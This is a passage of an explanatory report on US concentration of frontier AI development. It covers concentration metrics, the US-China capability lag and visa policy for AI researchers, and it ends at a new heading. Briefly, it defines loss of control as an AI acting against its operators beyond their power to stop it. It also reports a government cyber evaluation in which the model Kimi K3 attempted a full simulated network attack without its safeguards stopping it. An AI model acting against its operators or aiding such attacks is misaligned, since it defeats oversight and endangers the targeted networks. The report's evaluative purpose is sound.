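# Does concentrating advanced AI development in the United States make safety easier or harder?

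## What does it mean for AI development to be concentrated in the United States?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies build such systems, and the best known (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) are headquartered in the United States. Their closest foreign competitors are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The American companies recruit many of their researchers from abroad and train their models on chips that the US government does not let everyone buy. The government therefore influences where frontier AI comes from through its visa rules and through export controls, which limit sales of chips, chip-making tools or technology to particular countries or buyers.

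People who work on AI safety disagree about whether concentrating development in the United States helps. Some value an American lead because it could give developers time to be careful, and because a single government could then set the rules. Others see several companies in one country racing each other, with a foreign rival giving them a constant reason not to slow down. Both views rest on claims about how concentrated AI development is and how far ahead the United States is, and both measures depend on what counts as American.

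### Four meanings of "American"

National concentration is the degree to which frontier developers, their computing power and their staff are in one country. A developer can be American in any of four respects:

- its legal seat, meaning the country where the company is incorporated;
- its computing power, meaning the places where its data centres stand;
- its staff, meaning the places where they work (whatever their passports);
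- the law that binds it, meaning the government that can order it to do or stop doing something.

Google DeepMind shows that an AI developer's owner, staff and data centres can be in different countries. It belongs to a Californian company but has its headquarters in London, and Google's data centres are in many countries. American law governs the parent company, and British visa rules limit who can join the London team. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In December 2025, that model had the highest score in Epoch AI's table of capabilities.

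The Chinese company Z.ai is the reverse case. Its founders came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, but Chinese developers have long rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the US Department of Commerce had tightened its rules on such rentals and that Z.ai had allegedly delayed its releases as a result. American law thus affected a Chinese developer through chips in other countries.

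Statistics differ in how they count models developed in more than one country. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each system to the location of the primary organisation its authors are affiliated with. Poleg, who charts the computing power used for training, splits a multinational model equally among the countries involved. A Gemini model may therefore count entirely towards one country in the first chart and half towards each of two countries in the second.

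### Models: two countries, not one

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the nationality of AI models with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge how few firms control a market. The calculation takes each country's share of the models released in a year, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

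On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, a single country producing everything would score 10,000, two equal countries 5,000 and ten equal countries 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. When AI models are grouped by nationality, the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is provisional and based on only 23 models released up to July.

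The rise in the index reflects a duopoly of the United States and China, and does not mean that the United States pulled away from everyone else. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. Squaring those shares (48 and 41 per cent) gives about 2,320 points for China and 1,720 for the United States, and the rest of the world could add at most about 100. The total would be the same if the two countries swapped shares. Even a score of 5,539 is roughly what two countries would produce if one made two-thirds of the models and the other made one-third, regardless of which country made more.

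The results differ again when concentration is measured by company. Akimitsu puts the index for individual developers at about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which traces links between organisations rather than counting releases, reports 0.036 for AI models on a scale from 0 to 1, or 360 on Akimitsu's scale. That is equivalent to 28 organisations of equal size, which the paper still considers highly concentrated because the network has 1,204 organisations.

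Which of the two leading countries ranks first also depends on the sample. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Whatever the sample, such counts give a minor release the same weight as a record-breaking one. US developers have led on capability. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from a US developer (counting Google DeepMind as one). In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the leading public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

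By contrast, Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, drew about 66 per cent of activity on the routing platform OpenRouter in July 2026, while models from US developers drew 33 per cent. OpenRouter is only one platform, where software developers choose among models, and Akimitsu warns against treating its figures as a census of use.

Which of these figures matters depends on the danger. New hazardous capabilities will probably appear first in the highest-scoring models, which are American. Misuse of existing capabilities depends more on which models people can download, and many of those are Chinese.

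### Computing power, staff and law

The American share is largest in computing power. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent (GPUs are the chips on which most AI models train and run). A later Epoch AI estimate, based on data on chip purchases, counts computing power by owner instead of location, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American. It puts the share held by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data to put China's current share at around 11 per cent, measured by power capacity.

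The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Counting buildings gives a small server hall the same weight as a vast campus, so this is a poorer guide than the other two measures. All these national totals measure frontier development only loosely, because most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, in Epoch AI's estimate. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to Poleg. However, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes.

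There are fewer figures on staff. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States that year. Here, "American workforce" means people who work in the United States, whatever their origin.

No index measures legal authority over AI development, but the US government clearly has more of it over American developers than over Chinese ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out the same month, and US government evaluators tested it after its release by downloading the published weights.

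### How far ahead is the United States?

A lead is how many months earlier one developer or country reaches a given capability than the next. Almost no evaluators think Chinese developers have overtaken American ones at the frontier. According to Axios, the dispute is over how quickly the Chinese developers are catching up.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models reached similar scores. The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method borrowed from school examinations, treating models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a function that turns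 any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates θ for every model and uses it to find which older American model a new Chinese one is closest to in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to a later model.

Two further studies cover only hacking skills, comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which are available only through their developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

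| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general capability, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general capability, from January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains, April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall, June 2026 | about 6 |
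| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber only, June 2026 | about 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, then eight months old. In software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Developers can prepare for a public test. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the strategy of many laboratories, including American ones, is to buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight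 than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments, because it committed itself to its benchmarks before it saw the results and its private tests are harder to prepare for.

The lag also differs by skill. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. On simulated attacks against a whole company network, which require long planning, it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it used few simulations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was well behind the strongest American models both at writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and at attacking a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack,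 compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The lag of open-weight models also only approximates the lag of Chinese models, because American companies publish open-weight models too and some Chinese models are closed. The two lags are similar in 2026 because most of the leading open-weight models have been Chinese, but that could change.

It is hard to convert a gap in points into a lag in months. Open-weight models lag by four months, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points on Epoch AI's index. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. An open-weight model may match a four-month-old closed model just after a newer closed model has scored much higher.

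Percentage gaps between models' test scores are more misleading than gaps measured in months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index declared the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a similar finding from Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 per cent on the LiveBench benchmark in the autumn. Yet only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese. When most strong models solve most of a test, their scores are close however many months separate them. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on a school mathematics contest but lagged by eight months overall. Tests also become outdated quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, the benchmarks that defined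 the frontier at the time of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, were simple multiple-choice questions, word problems and single-function programming tasks.

Independent evaluations from 2026 suggest an American lead of four to eight months. Tom's Hardware suggests the lead could grow to as much as nine months if the curbs on rented chips last and American companies prevent distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. All these estimates are based on release dates, so they don't account for anything either side has built but not yet released.

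### What counts as safety

Safety here means avoiding three kinds of harm. Accidents are harms from a system that fails or behaves in a way nobody wanted. Loss of control is more serious, and happens when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Catastrophic misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on essential computer networks. Safety also includes the ability of institutions to prevent these harms through measures such as testing a model before release, delaying it if necessary and enforcing rules on unwilling developers.

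On this definition, an American lead counts towards safety only so far as it makes one of the three harms less likely or an institution better able to act, though it may also serve other aims, such as military strength or economic growth. The same test applies to a Chinese advance. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. This matters for misuse because of the model's abilities and because its developer planned to publish the weights. AISI points out that once the weights are published, no developer can monitor users or withdraw the model. An American model with the same abilities and form of release would raise the same concern.

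### From visas and chips to safety

Policy can affect safety by influencing where AI is developed. Visa rules influence where researchers work, and export controls influence where the best chips go. Together they help decide which country has the frontier developers. Location then affects how large a lead that country has over the next, how many developers are racing each other closely, and which government is responsible for them.

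Each of these affects safety differently. A longer lead could leave room for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. Having more close competitors could push each developer to cut its testing short. A single government responsible for all the developers could impose a common rule that binds them all at once, but if it chooses not to act, no other government has the same authority over them.

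Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the size of the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. Qian doubts that the measured lead guides decisions in Washington, where the fear of losing to China has persisted through a year of evaluations that showed Chinese models behind. Several people there told her that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing AI development, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how big it would need to be.

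## How do immigration rules decide who can work in American AI laboratories?

Foreign researchers need the US government's permission several times before they can settle at an American AI laboratory, whereas an American with the same doctorate can just accept the job. Officials did not design these rules around AI. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) quotes White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration policy.

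### From student visa to green card

When an Indian student applies for an F-1 student visa to start a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, a consular officer decides whether to grant it and can refuse it on security grounds, among others. These visas have no annual limit. Once admitted, she can stay for as long as her studies last, usually more than four years for a doctorate. Her university can also let her intern at a company through Curricular Practical Training (CPT).

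After graduating, she can work for a year under OPT, and for two more years if her degree is in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Her university recommends her, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), issues the work permit. OPT has no cap. *Closing America's Front Door* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that more graduates enter the US workforce through OPT each year than through any other work programme, including the H-1B. O'Brien works at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration.

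Her employer then has about three years to find her a longer visa, usually an H-1B. The government caps new H-1B visas at 85,000 a year, so each spring it holds a lottery among the candidates employers have registered. Kraus explains that all candidates enter a first draw, and those with US graduate degrees who lose enter a second. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so she could take a university research post without entering the lottery, but a private AI company could not hire her that way.

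The lottery can exclude workers whom employers badly want to keep. For fiscal year 2026, employers submitted 343,981 registrations, or about four for each visa. If those odds held every year, a worker would have about a 43 per cent chance of losing three years in a row. The real figure is lower because of the second draw and because USCIS selects extra registrations to allow for employers who never complete the paperwork.

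The O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has no cap and no lottery. The employer petitions on the same form as for an H-1B, according to El Cronista's *Trump administration updates USCIS form* (2026). USCIS judges evidence such as prizes, influential publications or a high salary. A new graduate with several widely cited papers may qualify when an equally good engineer who has published nothing does not.

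The last step is permanent residence, or a green card. In most cases the employer must first show the Department of Labor that no qualified American is available, though researchers with outstanding records can skip this. Congress also limits each country to 7 per cent of the employment-based and family-based green cards issued in a year, counting people by country of birth. About a third of elite AI researchers come from India and China, which have far more applicants than the limit allows. Indians in the busiest categories have waited more than a decade. The Trump administration promises faster processing through its $1 million Gold Card, but Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese buyers might still wait for years.

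Mint's *H-1B visa update* (2026) reports that Indians received 71 per cent of all H-1B approvals in fiscal 2024. Mint's *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* (2026) reports that they received only about half of the new approvals in the last fiscal year. Renewals probably help to explain the difference, because an H-1B normally lasts for up to six years but people in the green-card queue can keep renewing it.

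Despite these obstacles, most foreign researchers have stayed. O'Brien reports that three-quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the United States in 2023, though they graduated before the current restrictions.

### What has changed since 2025

Since September 2025 the Trump administration has acted on almost every step of this route. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026) describes where the main H-1B measures stood on 4 December 2026. The table adds the other measures.

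| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B payment (September 2025) | Applies to new H-1B workers who are abroad | Two courts have blocked it; appeal pending |
| Weighted lottery (December 2025) | Gives better-paid candidates up to four entries | In force |
| Wage rule (proposed March 2026) | Raises minimum pay for H-1B and green-card sponsorship | Not in effect; final version under White House review in November |
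| Fixed stays for students (July 2026) | Limits most stays to four years unless extended | A court has blocked it; appeal pending |
| CPT memos (August 2026) | Narrow the internships that students may take | Issued |
| $103,265 H-1B fee (proposed August 2026) | Applies to every petition under the cap | Not in effect; comments closed |
| $4,000 surcharge (extended September 2026) | Applies to larger companies with mostly H-1B or L-1 (company transfer) staff | In force |
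| Order on layoffs (September 2026) | Tells agencies to consider a sponsor's layoffs | In force, but no new standards yet |
| OPT fees (proposed October 2026) | $70,000 for a first recommendation, $30,000 for each later one | Not in effect; comments closed |

President Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B payment by proclamation on 19 September 2025. Most employers otherwise pay the government about $3,380 for an H-1B petition, according to the National Law Review's *First Circuit Keeps Block on H-1B $100,000 Fee* (2026). The payment did not apply to students who changed to an H-1B inside the United States or to workers renewing one.

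Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B payment is lawful. In 2025, a district court in Washington, DC, upheld the proclamation that imposed it, according to Mondaq's *$100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026). On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled in favour of 20 states, finding that the payment was a tax Congress had not authorised. The government appealed, and the payment briefly returned while the First Circuit appeals court considered whether to suspend the ruling. The court refused to do so on 24 July, according to the National Law Review's *First Circuit Denies Government’s Request to Stay Decision Striking Down $100,000 H-1B* (2026).

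Trump nevertheless extended the $100,000 H-1B fee on 18 September, to 21 September 2027. On 30 September a California judge, Haywood Gilliam, blocked both the original fee and the extension until the agencies follow the normal rule-making procedure. The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that the government is not collecting the fee now, but that USCIS says it will if the courts allow it. A separate case by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is before the appeals court in Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* (2026).

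The proposed $103,265 fee would reach more people, because it includes graduates who are already in the country. It also rests on a different power, the authority to recover the cost of immigration services. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) sets out the calculation:

$8,777,488,035 ÷ 85,000 petitions = $103,264.57, rounded to $103,265

The first number covers costs at six agencies and offices, including the immigration courts, so H-1B employers would pay for much more than their own petitions. The calculation assumes that employers would still use all 85,000 visas at that price. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) says the rule would apply to petitions filed in 2027 if DHS adopts it.

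The rule on student stays could matter most to doctoral candidates, who usually need more than four years. According to Physics Today (2026), DHS says the rule restores federal oversight, while universities warn that it may deter applicants. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18 per cent of international students who planned to complete a doctorate and stay said they would "definitely" not have chosen the United States under such a rule, and 31 per cent said "probably" not. These answers may overstate how many would actually have gone elsewhere. The rule would also require many graduates to apply for an extension of stay as well as a work permit, which could delay their first jobs, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). A Massachusetts court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect.

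A smaller change affects internships. According to Mitropoulos and Richard (2026), *DHS signals heightened scrutiny of CPT programs as additional H-1B changes loom*, two DHS memos indicate that curricular practical training (CPT) must be integral to a curriculum required of all students. An optional summer internship at an AI company might not meet that test.

Universities would have to pay the proposed fees before recommending a student for OPT. DHS accepts that universities may pass the cost on to students or employers, according to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026). For a STEM graduate who used all three years of OPT, the fees would total $100,000. Duane Morris' *Homeland Security Proposes $70,000 And $30,000 Fees For F-1 Optional Practical Training* (2026) reports that the rule would take effect 60 days after DHS adopts it and would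 not apply to people already on OPT until they made a further request.

O'Brien thinks fees of this size would "essentially destroy the OPT program". DHS estimates that they would raise $8.4 billion to $16.5 billion a year, so it appears to expect otherwise. Even the lower figure would require 84,000 students a year at $100,000 each. Few universities could absorb that cost for every graduate, so the outcome would depend on how many employers were willing to pay.

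### Fewer registrations, but more from AI companies

Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the fiscal 2027 lottery, 38 per cent fewer than the year before (Business Today, 2026). An immigration lawyer quoted in the article says some employers did not enter while they waited to see how the new rules would work.

The White House points out that the share of candidates with at least a US master's degree rose from 45.1 to 66.1 per cent. Multiplying those shares by the totals shows that the number of such candidates fell by about 10 per cent, from about 155,000 in the first year to 140,000 in the second, while the number of other candidates fell by about 62 per cent. The remaining candidates had better odds because there were two or three registrations per visa instead of four. The smaller lottery therefore probably helped many of the graduates whom AI companies want.

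Employers hiring from abroad, however, paid the $100,000 H-1B fee for only a little over 700 petitions in a year, according to Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*. Some employers may have postponed hiring until the courts ruled.

According to company filings, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at the chip designer Nvidia between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026. They fell by 64 per cent at Google, 30 per cent at Amazon and 20 per cent at Microsoft, which are all far larger employers. The later quarter ran from January to March 2026, when the $100,000 payment was still in force.

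These figures come from a Business Insider analysis of Labor Department data. Employers seek certification before they file a visa petition, so 59 applications do not mean 59 new researchers, and some may be for people who already held an H-1B. The increases may also reflect how fast the two laboratories were growing. Still, the payment did not stop either company from seeking foreign staff.

### Why rich laboratories can absorb the cost

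A recruiter quoted by Business Today called the $100,000 visa payment "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher". Some AI companies have offered individual researchers more than $100 million, so the payment would add less than 0.1% to the cost of such a hire. At a university, the payment exceeds a year's salary for most postdoctoral researchers. According to The Scientist (2026), it has in effect paused universities' recruitment of new staff who needed the visa.

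A rich laboratory can also improve its odds in the weighted lottery. The government divides pay in each occupation into four levels, and a candidate gets one entry at Level I and four at Level IV. If each entry had a one-in-five chance, a Level I candidate would win about 20 per cent of the time and a Level IV candidate about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴). Because the level depends on the wage offered, a company can reach Level IV by paying a new graduate far above the going rate, but a start-up that offers a modest salary and shares usually cannot.

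Salaries are compared only within the same occupation. In Kraus's example, a well-paid event planner can therefore have better odds than a young AI engineer on an ordinary engineer's salary. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the change would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3 per cent. Companies may also stop sponsoring new graduates if they think the odds are too low.

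The Labor Department's wage rule would favour the same employers. As proposed, it would raise the minimum pay for an entry-level job from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay in that occupation, and for a top-level job from the 67th to the 88th, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances* (2026). A laboratory that already pays above the 88th percentile would not need to raise pay.

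The two proposed fees would total $203,265 for a graduate who spent three years on OPT at a start-up and then moved to an H-1B. The university would owe $100,000 and the start-up the rest. Universities would not owe the H-1B fee for their own staff, but state freezes prevent some from using the visa. Texas has frozen new H-1B petitions for state-funded posts until the end of its 2027 legislative session, and Florida has a similar freeze at its public universities.

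If these measures take effect, foreign graduates will probably concentrate in the few companies that can afford to sponsor them. The leading American laboratories could remain well staffed while universities and smaller developers lose people.

### Outsourcing, fraud and American jobs

The administration argues that employers have used the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. NDTV Profit's *Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Rule Until 2027* (2026) reports that Trump's reasons for extending the $100,000 payment included lower-cost outsourcing and underemployment among American graduates. The White House says registrations from the largest IT staffing and outsourcing companies fell by 92 per cent after the payment and the weighted lottery took effect. The administration issued the order on layoffs because it is also concerned about companies that sponsor foreign workers while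 dismissing Americans.

Some employers abuse the immigration rules. The Scientist describes a technology company that underpaid H-1B workers by subcontracting them to other organisations, including the University of California, San Francisco. In May 2026 the immigration enforcement agency ICE said it had identified 10,000 students at suspect OPT employers, according to a law firm's page, *DHS to Propose New Rule for Granting Parole to Certain Entrepreneurs*. The Center for Immigration Studies' *New Regulation Would Change Open-Ended Stays for Certain Visa Programs* argues that the government should end OPT because no statute authorises it.

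Shen (2026) opposes the flat fee in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members hire many of these graduates. He accepts that DHS has documented serious fraud, but objects that nearly all the money would come from honest students, schools and employers, and that none would be set aside for fighting fraud. Likewise, the freezes at universities in Texas and Florida are unlikely to reduce H-1B fraud, because most of it involves private consulting, contracting and IT companies.

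A cancer researcher in Texas told The Scientist that universities have no reason to prefer H-1B workers, since hiring from abroad is slower and more expensive. This argument is persuasive for universities, but less so for outsourcing companies that can recover the cost through lower pay. Kraus concedes that foreign AI researchers may compete with some Americans for jobs, but says they also create jobs, and that companies may respond to restrictions by hiring abroad. Mint reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India.

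The 92 per cent fall is the administration's best evidence, and it is consistent with the large drop in candidates without a US master's degree. But we can't tell how much of it the payment caused, because the weighted lottery began in the same season and is still in force. The fall also concerns outsourcing companies, which recruit heavily from abroad, so it supports the original payment better than the two proposed fees, which would apply largely to graduates of American universities. The $4,000 surcharge is closer to the stated problem because it applies only to companies with at least 50 US employees, more than half of them on H-1B or L-1 visas.

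### Why the supply of researchers would shrink later

Most of these measures exempt people who already have jobs. The $103,265 fee, for instance, would not apply when an H-1B worker renews a visa or changes employer. Laboratories' staff would therefore change little at first.

The losses would start with students who decide not to come. Someone who turns down an American doctorate in 2026 would have graduated in about 2031 or 2032, so laboratories would not have one fewer candidate until then. In the meantime, companies could hire from the students already enrolled, and their staff numbers would not reflect the smaller intake.

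Evidence on that intake is mixed. Ramya Kumar, a polymer scientist at the Colorado School of Mines, told The Scientist that fewer international graduate students had enrolled there after visa disruptions in 2025. According to Kraus, early national data for that year suggested a smaller fall than some observers had expected. Researchers writing for the Hoover Institution forecast that the new policies will cut the supply of STEM talent through universities by at least a third. Courts have since blocked some of those policies, and DHS has yet to adopt others.

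The OPT fees would have a faster effect, because they apply at graduation. If DHS adopted them early in 2027, companies could lose some of that summer's graduates. Repealing the restrictions would not restore the supply of foreign scientists as quickly. The Texas researcher expects them to hesitate even after the fees and freezes end, and a student who has begun a doctorate in another country is unlikely to start again in the United States.

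## Would the most capable AI be built elsewhere if researchers were kept out?

Keeping foreign researchers out of the United States would lead to the most capable AI being built elsewhere only if American laboratories depend on them and they could do the same work in another country. There is good evidence that the laboratories depend on them. Economists disagree about how much a country loses when skilled workers can't get visas, and none of the main studies covers AI laboratories.

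### How many leading researchers came from abroad?

Most estimates are based on researchers with papers at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, covered the 2019 conference and then the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It counted people as coming from the country where they took their first degree. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) applied this method to almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference.

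Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) and ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* list the origins of authors at American institutions in 2019 and 2022. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* cites figures on students and founders from the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* describes hiring at Meta.

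| Group | Sample | How it assigns origin | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers at US institutions | NeurIPS 2019 | First degree | 31% US, 27% China, 11% India, 11% Europe | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| Leading researchers at US institutions | NeurIPS 2022 | First degree | 37% US, 38% China | ITIF |
| Leading researchers at US institutions | NeurIPS 2025 | First degree | About 35% US, 35% China | The Economist |
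| Contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 483 people, 2025 | Any degree | 15% have a degree from China | The Economist |
| First hires for Meta's Superintelligence Lab | 11 people, June 2025 | Immigrant status and birth | All immigrants, 7 born in China | Metz and Tan |
| Full-time graduate students in AI-related fields | US universities, no year given | "From abroad", not defined further | 70% | Economic Innovation Group |
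| Top US AI companies | 43 companies, no year given | At least one immigrant founder | 65% | Economic Innovation Group |

The GPT-5 figure is lower than the others partly because OpenAI's list includes marketing, design and leadership staff.

A first degree is an imperfect guide to origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China but took his first degree at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American. The method also counts a graduate of a Beijing university as Chinese even if she is now a US citizen.

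New visa rules would affect far fewer people than these percentages suggest, because many foreign-born researchers are already citizens or permanent residents. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that H-1B workers hold 4.3 per cent of American AI jobs. This excludes holders of other visas and graduates working under Optional Practical Training (OPT). Estimates of the total number of AI jobs range from about 50,000 to 200,000. Nearly four in five of the AI workers who received new H-1Bs in fiscal 2024 had completed their education at American universities, so deterring students would reduce the number of these workers more than restricting hiring from abroad.

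### Most of those who came have stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tested whether Chinese researchers in the United States were going home. MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who had a first degree from China and were doing research at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 worked in 2025 and found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. In a sample this small, chance alone could shift the retention rate by about seven percentage points either way.

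Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral or postdoctoral researchers. They stayed through visa delays, pandemic travel bans and growing political suspicion of Chinese scientists. The group's retention rate is close to the roughly 90 per cent that was usual for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates.

The ten who moved to China had disproportionate influence. Two founded companies, two took leading posts at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. His company makes the Kimi models, which include the highest-scoring Chinese model.

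### A smaller share now comes

The Carnegie study followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, so it can't show whether others have kept coming. The later NeurIPS samples suggest that a growing share of Chinese researchers never leave China. About a third of the authors with Chinese first degrees were working or studying in China in 2019, according to The Economist. That share rose to 58 per cent in 2022 and 68 per cent in 2025.

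However, a falling share does not have to mean a falling number. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, according to MacroPolo, and 5,290 in 2025, according to KrASIA. Over the same period, the share of authors working in the United States fell from 59 to 32 per cent. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number of authors working in the United States still doubled, and the number of those with Chinese first degrees grew about 2.6 times:

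- 2019: 1,428 × 0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 227
- 2025: 5,290 × 0.32 × 0.35 ≈ 592

These are relative sizes, not headcounts, and some of the growth may come from people who arrived before 2019. Still, the United States seems to have attracted a smaller share of a much larger group.

The Economist also found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. This is compatible with Carnegie's 87 per cent because the 2025 figure includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States. It also leaves out people who no longer publish at NeurIPS, and many researchers at American frontier laboratories now publish little, so the real share of returnees may be lower.

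Data on migration from other countries look worse for the United States. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the number of AI scholars moving there had dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. The chart in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026) shows net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both 12-month averages. Net flow can fall because more people leave, even if just as many arrive. The data also exclude AI researchers in China, so they provide little evidence about the United States' main rival. Among the countries covered, the United States still had by far the largest net gain. None of the others gained more than about five in 2025, so none has replaced it as the main destination.

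### Did investigations drive Chinese scientists away?

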